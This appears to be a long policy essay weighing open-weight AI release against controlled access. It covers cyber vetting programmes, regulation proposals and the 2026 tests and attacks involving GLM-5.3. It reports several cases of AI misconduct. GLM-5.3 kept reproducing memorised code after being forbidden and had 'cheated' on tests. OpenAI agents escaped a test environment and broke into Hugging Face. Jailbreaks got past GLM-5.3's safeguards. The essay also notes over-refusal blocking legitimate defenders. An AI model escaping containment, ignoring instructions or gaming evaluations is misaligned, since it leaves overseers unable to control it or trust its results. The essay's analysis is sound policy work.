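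His examples from other industries are better evidence for outside scrutiny than for unrestricted release. Independent researchers test medicines and investigators study air crashes, but regulators still decide which drugs companies may sell and which aircraft may fly. Correcting errors also works best when the first mistakes are survivable.

A research commons would need to offer more than cheap subscriptions, because scientists studying how a model works or how its safeguards fail often need to examine and alter its weights. The commons could give these scientists the weights without publishing them, provided someone independent of the developers decided who could join. Konwinski's argument therefore supports much wider access for researchers, but open weights only where the benefit of extra scrutiny outweighs the added risk of misuse.

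### Private AI for dissidents

Asking a company's AI for help can be dangerous for people who live under hostile governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with activists at the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company whose staff may be able to read them. A government can demand the records, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop instead, her questions stay there.

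Payment is another obstacle. Gladstein says that closed models generally require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, while anyone can download an open model. Free services weaken this point, and a government that controls the internet can block download sites. But people can pass a downloaded model from one computer to another without a company's permission.

Gladstein says his foundation has trained dozens of prominent activists to use AI over the past year. Some have built apps to support the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples show that small groups find AI useful, though the examples come from an organisation that promotes it. Gladstein also doesn't compare how much AI helps activists with how much it helps the police who pursue them. He acknowledges that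 authoritarian states, especially China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale.

The models that dissidents can run privately are also still limited. Gladstein admits that those small enough for a phone cannot power the personal assistants that activists need. In *Open vs. Closed*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) says that whether AI becomes centralised like nuclear power or democratic like solar power will depend partly on how practical it is to run models on local hardware.

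The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would meet part of the need without open weights if it worked, though the dissident would still have to trust the company's engineering, and her government could still force the company out of the country. Open weights therefore offer people in her position something that cheap access cannot. But these people need only a model good enough for planning, writing and programming, not the strongest in the world, so a government could accept Gladstein's argument in full and still oppose publishing the weights of a model that could help to make a weapon.

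### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports decentralisation but thinks it is unsafe unless defence is easier than attack. In *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he argues that people should speed up technologies that protect better than they destroy and that work without giving more power to a central authority.

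He imagines a new virus spreading in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. Buildings filter their air, people carry testers that can detect the virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home when they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. These defences work whether the virus came from an animal, an accident or an attacker, and they don't require anyone to watch the whole population for signs of a plot.

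Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to conflict until the strongest party rules. He therefore criticises people who would spread AI without attending to defence. They might avoid one dictator, but they would leave the world open to catastrophe, or to someone who offers protection and then never gives up power. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises a similar concern. Buterin objects to a central protector because the protector can itself be dangerous. He thinks militaries would be the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their militaries from safety laws.

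His approach depends on building the defences in time. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for many of these projects. He responded by proposing legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster.

If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover every such chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and leave another's running. Consumer computers would be exempt. Even this defender of decentralisation would let central bodies halt the largest AI systems in an emergency, but not keep those systems for themselves.

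Air filters and vaccines don't require anyone to publish a frontier model. Buterin generally favours openness, and Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes him supporting "a security-focused open-source movement" over closed companies. But he thought the most powerful models would probably stay closed. His argument supports open release where it strengthens defence, but also gives a reason to withhold capabilities that mostly help attackers.

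### Would a balance among billions be stable?

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied to Zuckerberg within days in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares open distribution to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good shoot better than the bad. Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other. Wroe sees no assurance that billions of people with superintelligence would reach a stable balance. Even if they eventually did, severe cyberattacks might do permanent damage first.

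The nuclear comparison overstates how much the number of holders matters. Billions of people already live together despite having knives, cars and computers, because most attacks with these do limited damage and the police can usually respond afterwards. Competing interests can restrain people who fear losing a lawsuit, a customer or their freedom, but they do little to restrain someone who wants mass destruction and doesn't care what happens next. Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power is therefore most plausible for law and business, and least plausible where a single attack could kill millions.

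Wroe also challenges the comparison with open-source software, which Zuckerberg uses to argue that widely shared systems become more secure. Many users can find and fix accidental flaws in a program, but such fixes don't stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards. This also limits Konwinski's argument, because although more researchers may discover how a model could be misused, they cannot repair the copy on a criminal's computer.

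Wroe's other main objection is that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between open distribution and authoritarian control. Wroe wants accountable, elected governments to regulate AI, with access widening as defences improve. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats every safeguard as a step towards tyranny. But Wroe goes too far when he says nobody suggests giving governments unlimited access and everyone else very little. At least one forum essay has argued that a single person might be the safest holder of superintelligence, and another post predicts joint American and Chinese control.

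Elected governments can also fail in the ways Howard and Buterin describe, by letting large companies shape the rules or by exempting their own armed forces. A dissident in Iran has no elected government to regulate AI on her behalf, yet rules made in Washington or Canberra would still determine which models she could download.

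## The case for controlled access

A developer can let millions of people use a model without releasing its weights. Supporters of controlled access therefore see an alternative to both monopoly and open release. They would let almost everyone use most of a strong model's abilities and restrict only the abilities most likely to cause serious harm.

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave this approach its name. AI researchers had mostly debated which code and models to publish. Shevlane pointed out that developers can also let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer then needs use controls, which limit what people may do with the model, and modification controls, which stop them from getting around those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it.

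Modification controls can fail on closed models too, if customers can fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But the developer of a closed model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, while nobody can do that once the weights are public.

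### Buying time to adapt

Restricting a dangerous ability rarely keeps it scarce for long, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the delay is still worthwhile if society uses it to prepare.

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but objects that matching a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a lasting ban would have to restrict more and more people. Within a couple of years, an AI that can help a novice hack the power grid may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough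 plot of soil comes under suspicion.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Enforcement was feasible only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between frontier models gaining an ability and widely available models matching it. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage developers to build defensive tools on the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Short delays before open release and tests that reveal a dangerous ability early both lengthen the buffer.

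She doesn't promise that this will work, because the buffer may be too short or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put a similar idea into practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. In a draft it accidentally published, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

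Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations whose software many others rely on. The aim was to let these organisations repair their software before attackers had a model of similar strength. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

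By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 serious flaws. Of the 1,752 that human reviewers had checked, about 91% were real and about 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

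Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but many maintainers are volunteers with little time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies can move faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Defenders can therefore do a lot without the restricted model. A head start helps them only to the extent that people have time to make and install repairs.

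Most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, which brought the total to about 200. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, at most about one in a thousand of them had access. Until May, Anthropic also required partners to keep their findings confidential (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*).

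Choosing a few partners made some sense, because a fix from one large supplier protects every customer who installs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. But an organisation that writes its own software gains little from Apple's or Microsoft's fixes and would face the same attackers once similar models spread.

Anthropic widened access over the following months. It released Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards against misuse. In August it put Mythos 5 into its security product and launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

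### How companies vet defenders

By October, security workers could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Much of the work involves penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
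| Defense | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Penetration testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name and registration number and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can instead offer a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Approved organisations must also secure their accounts, because anyone who stole a login would gain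 the same abilities.

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so those for biology stay in place. Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do and has people review requests that its automated systems flag, though some organisations are exempt from data retention. Users may work on their own systems and take part in bug bounties, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but they need separate approval to do security work for customers. If Anthropic sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

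OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. It says in an announcement that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" (OpenAI). An earlier version had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The ordinary model would not write an exploit for it. A vetted user could get the exploit, but only the most permissive model would run it against a live system.

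In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general model for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for cybersecurity. On an internal test of the riskiest tasks, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together, the specialised model completed 95% of requests, while the general model completed 1.5% with its filters and 2% without them (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Most approved defenders therefore still cannot use the abilities OpenAI considers most dangerous.

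The next model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) also reported a dispute over monitoring. OpenAI had told some Daybreak Blue users that it would use their sessions to improve its models even if they had opted out. Security workers feared they would be training a competitor. The company then said users could still opt out of having their work used for training, and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse. Monitoring lets a developer catch abuse, but it also shows the developer how its customers work and where their systems are weak.

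### Who counts as trusted?

Under these programmes, a private company decides who may use the strongest tools for security work and judges its own safeguards. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and it released Fable 5 later that month. The safeguards may well have been ready by then, but the decision shows how much depends on one company's judgement.

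Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but this is weaker than a right of appeal to someone outside the company. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the conditions for access.

Small defenders, such as bug hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply for the Defense tier, though it requires a paid account and proof of identity. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still see permitted requests blocked.

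Poorer countries have fewer alternatives if a foreign company refuses them access. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centres offering AI chips. Organisations elsewhere must send their data abroad or run a smaller open-weight model on their own machines. He argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would make these countries more dependent on foreign companies and drive people towards unsupervised providers.

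Gomes points to smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit of having them. Gomes would prefer to let weights spread and build safeguards into the chips that run them, but chips already in use lack such features. He also accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity open to oversight. His argument is strongest against restriction alone, and supporters of controlled access could answer much of it by paying for access in countries that cannot afford it.

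Money would not remove the dependence on the US government, which helps review every applicant for Anthropic's Specialized tier and in June 2026 ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Anthropic's proposals

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter defending such models. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

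Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a ban on published ones would not stop it. His other fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the AI itself will have harmful aims. He agrees that open weights may raise these risks, but criminals would ignore a ban that applied to law-abiding American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

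- **Chip controls.** The United States and its companies should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and the government should stop smuggling.
- **Action against distillation.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies much of its ability cheaply. Amodei says that large operations of this kind have helped Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier.
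- **Mandatory testing.** Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt.

The testing rule could still prevent some open releases, because if an open-weight model fails, its developer cannot rely on filters or user screening. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models should therefore trigger concern at lower levels of dangerous capability. Their view carries extra weight because some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes such models and would have to meet the stricter standard. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open-weight models safer, and wants test results to settle whether they are too risky.

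American testing rules would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-made biological weapons, since these would threaten China too.

### Does regulation concentrate power?

Anthropic would gain commercially from some of these measures. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, many of which give away models that compete with its paid service. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal.

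In August 2026, in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei responded to a concern shared by many people in Silicon Valley, who assume that large companies will capture any regulator and use it to shut out rivals. He called the choice between regulated concentration and wide distribution a false one. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also thinks that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because those with the most compute gain the most.

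His best evidence is the design of particular rules. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic has also asked for tougher tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would burden Anthropic more than a start-up.

This answers the charge better for small companies than for large open-weight developers. Moonshot and Meta are close enough to the frontier to face serious tests, and are also the most able to undercut Anthropic's prices. A justified rule can still help the company that proposed it, which is a good reason to have someone else write the tests and judge the results.

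In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would assess large models for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those dangers. The government could block a release only on these grounds, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could be officials or government-licensed private organisations. Private testers would need some protection from the companies they judge, especially if those companies paid them or could choose among them.

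### Putting access under public rules

Toh and Jain would extend public control from the models to the people who use them. They propose three tiers of access:

- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited models for education. Anyone could use them anonymously, and open weights would be appropriate.
- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business. The more capable the model, the more its users would have to identify themselves and accept monitoring.
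- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations could use them, with full records, and nobody could publish the weights.

A regulator would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the model's access tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

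The proposal would be much stricter than present practice, in which anyone can use Fable 5.2. It would also come too late for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close to the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. No regulator can now move those copies into a restricted tier. The proposal would work better for future releases, if the countries where developers work agreed to enforce it.

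American policy has so far concentrated on testing models. An executive order from the Trump administration gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI. By August 2026, according to Amodei, the administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release, along with open-weight models as they approached the frontier.

Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that they had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

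Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement close to the licensing that Howard opposed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

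Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, so those measures would come too late to protect the lead time that Project Glasswing was meant to use.

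## Cyberattacks: does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start that lasted about five months. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which, like Claude Mythos Preview, can turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. Z.ai published the weights after a two-week delay, so criminals and security teams can now run the same model.

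Attackers benefit from a flaw as soon as they can exploit it, but defenders benefit only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Much of the disagreement about open models and hacking is over how quickly defenders can write and install fixes.

### Why better tools can help attackers first

The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the offence–defence balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. Cheap AI that searches for flaws works much like a large increase in investment by both sides.

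A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the advantage can switch. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and the defender each have a tool that finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. Attackers can use any flaw they find that the defender has not repaired. If the defender repairs a share r of the flaws it finds, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × x × (1 − rx).

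| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. More generally, the turning point comes when each side finds a share 1/(2r) of the flaws, where r is the share of the flaws it finds that the defender repairs. A defender that repairs half or less never gets past that point, so better tools keep helping attackers.

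A head start for defenders makes a large difference. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side's tool independently finds 50% of them and the defender repairs all the flaws its tool finds, attackers are left with 25 they can use. If the defender's tool finds 90% while the attackers' tool still finds 50%, attackers are left with only five.

The example understates the risk to defenders in one way, because a single flaw may be enough for a break-in. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender repairs all it finds, attackers have a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed. But the example also overstates the risk, because two copies of the same model will probably find many of the same flaws. A company that checks its program with an open model before selling it can therefore remove much of what an attacker with that model would have found.

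*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that defenders gain their eventual advantage only if companies invest in security. A defender who invests nothing will lose to any attacker who does invest. The same open model might therefore make a large bank safer and a small clinic less safe.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely across kinds of conflict, and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour attack, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). "Balance" can also refer to different things, including how often attacks happen, how much damage they do and how difficult they are. For that reason, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to move the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours.

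### Publishing a flaw and publishing a tool that finds flaws

Security researchers have published software flaws for decades, usually after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when such openness helps defenders. It draws on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that software flaws are hard to keep secret and that programmers who learn of one have a reason to fix it. By contrast, an army that published a map of its landmines would tell its enemy a great deal and get little useful information from outsiders in return.

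Openness therefore tends to help defenders if attackers would probably have discovered the information anyway, and if defenders can develop a good remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Software often meets these conditions, since one team can write a fix that millions of computers install automatically. But no software update can stop people from believing a convincing email. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that computer security's habits of openness would work as well in AI.

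These conditions may not hold in software either. The volunteers who wrote a program may have abandoned it, or a factory may be unable to stop its machines for an update. In such cases, publishing a flaw helps attackers exploit it but does little to help the owner.

The long record of publishing individual flaws only partly supports releasing models that find them. A program's maker can learn exactly what to repair from a report of a single flaw. Anyone can use a published model to look for thousands of flaws, but the maker benefits only after someone has run the model on the program, checked the results and written the repairs.

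### Tests of GLM-5.3

Tests of hacking ability score models separately on finding flaws and exploiting them, and GLM-5.3 did best at finding them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai also ran the model on 269 real software projects and counted 2,436 flaws, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity. The article adds that the model did less well than Western models on other security tests.

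The most worrying results concern exploits. In tests at Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The difference is too small to show that either model is better. These results mean that anyone can now download roughly the ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

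In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so this difference matters mainly because weak safeguards make misuse easier for people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

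Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, but government testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February (CAISI). In September, it judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

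Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 harder scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to plan an attack on a simulated network, carry it out in several dependent stages and recover when something failed. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

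Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had drawn on code remembered from its training (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers the original program can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Closed models rely on memory too, so this weakens comparisons between open and closed models less than it weakens claims about how well any model would do on unfamiliar software. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it, and a tool that ignores instructions is also a risk to the defenders who use it.

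GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, so all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. *GLM-5.3*, the description Z.ai published with the weights, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up that training. But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Other groups with enough skill and compute could try similar training on weights that are already public, so an open model's hacking ability can grow after its release.

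### Kimi K3 and Lambert's reply

A model can be strong in general and still be fairly weak at hacking. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was more capable overall than most of its open rivals. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

In the first, the models tried to develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses. With their safeguards off, the best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none, though it got further towards a full exploit than GLM-5.2.

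The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI took as evidence that it could attack small, badly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

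The simulated network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the intruder partway through the attack. The designers had also made sure that a route to the target existed. These results, like Irregular's, are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how many real attacks would succeed.

In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher and prominent advocate of open models, responded to the warnings about GLM-5.3 by saying that nobody had traced any grave attack to it. The weights had been public for at most two months by then, so attackers had had little time to build tools around them. Such attacks are also difficult to trace, because victims often cannot tell which model helped an intruder, and a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with Z.ai.

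Lambert's observation is still useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a wave of attacks that shut down power grids or hospitals would have been obvious whatever software the attackers had used. The observation is much weaker evidence about ordinary theft and extortion, where a model could make thousands of small attacks cheaper without anyone knowing it had been used.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

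Attacks by people using AI increased in the months after GLM-5.3's release. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

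Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many did or which models the attackers used. It also does not measure damage, since a single report may concern a few customer records or millions.

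On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). Critical infrastructure means services such as power, water and healthcare, where an intrusion can endanger people as well as data. The warning does not establish that open-weight models made the campaigns possible.

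The British account gives the clearest link to open models, but even there they were only one of two sources. The timing of the rise doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. The rise began in September, just after Z.ai published that model's weights, but GLM-5.2 had come out in June and Kimi K3 in July, and closed models were improving as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were already worried in June that GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper, since it cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models.

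Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably have bought stolen or resold accounts, which are less dependable because a company can close them if it notices the abuse. Open weights therefore probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has shown how much.

### The PHP flaws

An alarming episode of the autumn began when security researchers used closed models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to PHP's maintainers, who issued emergency repairs on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026).

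Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before website owners could install the patches, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). A published patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. AI makes that comparison faster, so owners have less time to update.

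By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). This was better than many had feared. Attackers might have found the same flaws first and used them in secret, and then nobody would have known to release a patch.

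Keeping the models closed may have helped the researchers find the flaws before criminals did, but it did not prevent the danger, since the leak and the repairs were enough to alert attackers. The episode mainly shows how much the safety of the web depends on the few days between a repair's release and its installation. A large broadcaster can restrict its website for a day while its engineers work, but someone who runs a small shop's website may not hear about the flaw until much later.

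### When defenders need an open model

Supporters of openness got their best example when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack.

Accounts differ on why Hugging Face chose a Chinese open model. Axios reported that safeguards on American models had blocked the work, while The Stack reported that US government restrictions had kept Hugging Face from using Anthropic's newest Claude models. Both may be true, and in either case the victim of an attack could not rely on the leading closed models when it needed them. An open-weight model worked because nobody outside the company had to approve its use. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also avoid sending outsiders its records of the attack, which may contain passwords and private data.

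The vetted access that Anthropic now offers for such work would meet part of this need. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is a long time during a break-in, so organisations would have to apply before they were attacked. They would also have to trust that neither the company nor the government would suspend the service when they needed it.

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face to analyse what the intruder had done, even though it was well behind the leading closed models at writing exploits. The case is therefore a strong argument for making capable open models available to defenders, but a much weaker one for publishing the best exploit-writing models. The attack came from a closed developer's system, so keeping the model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face.

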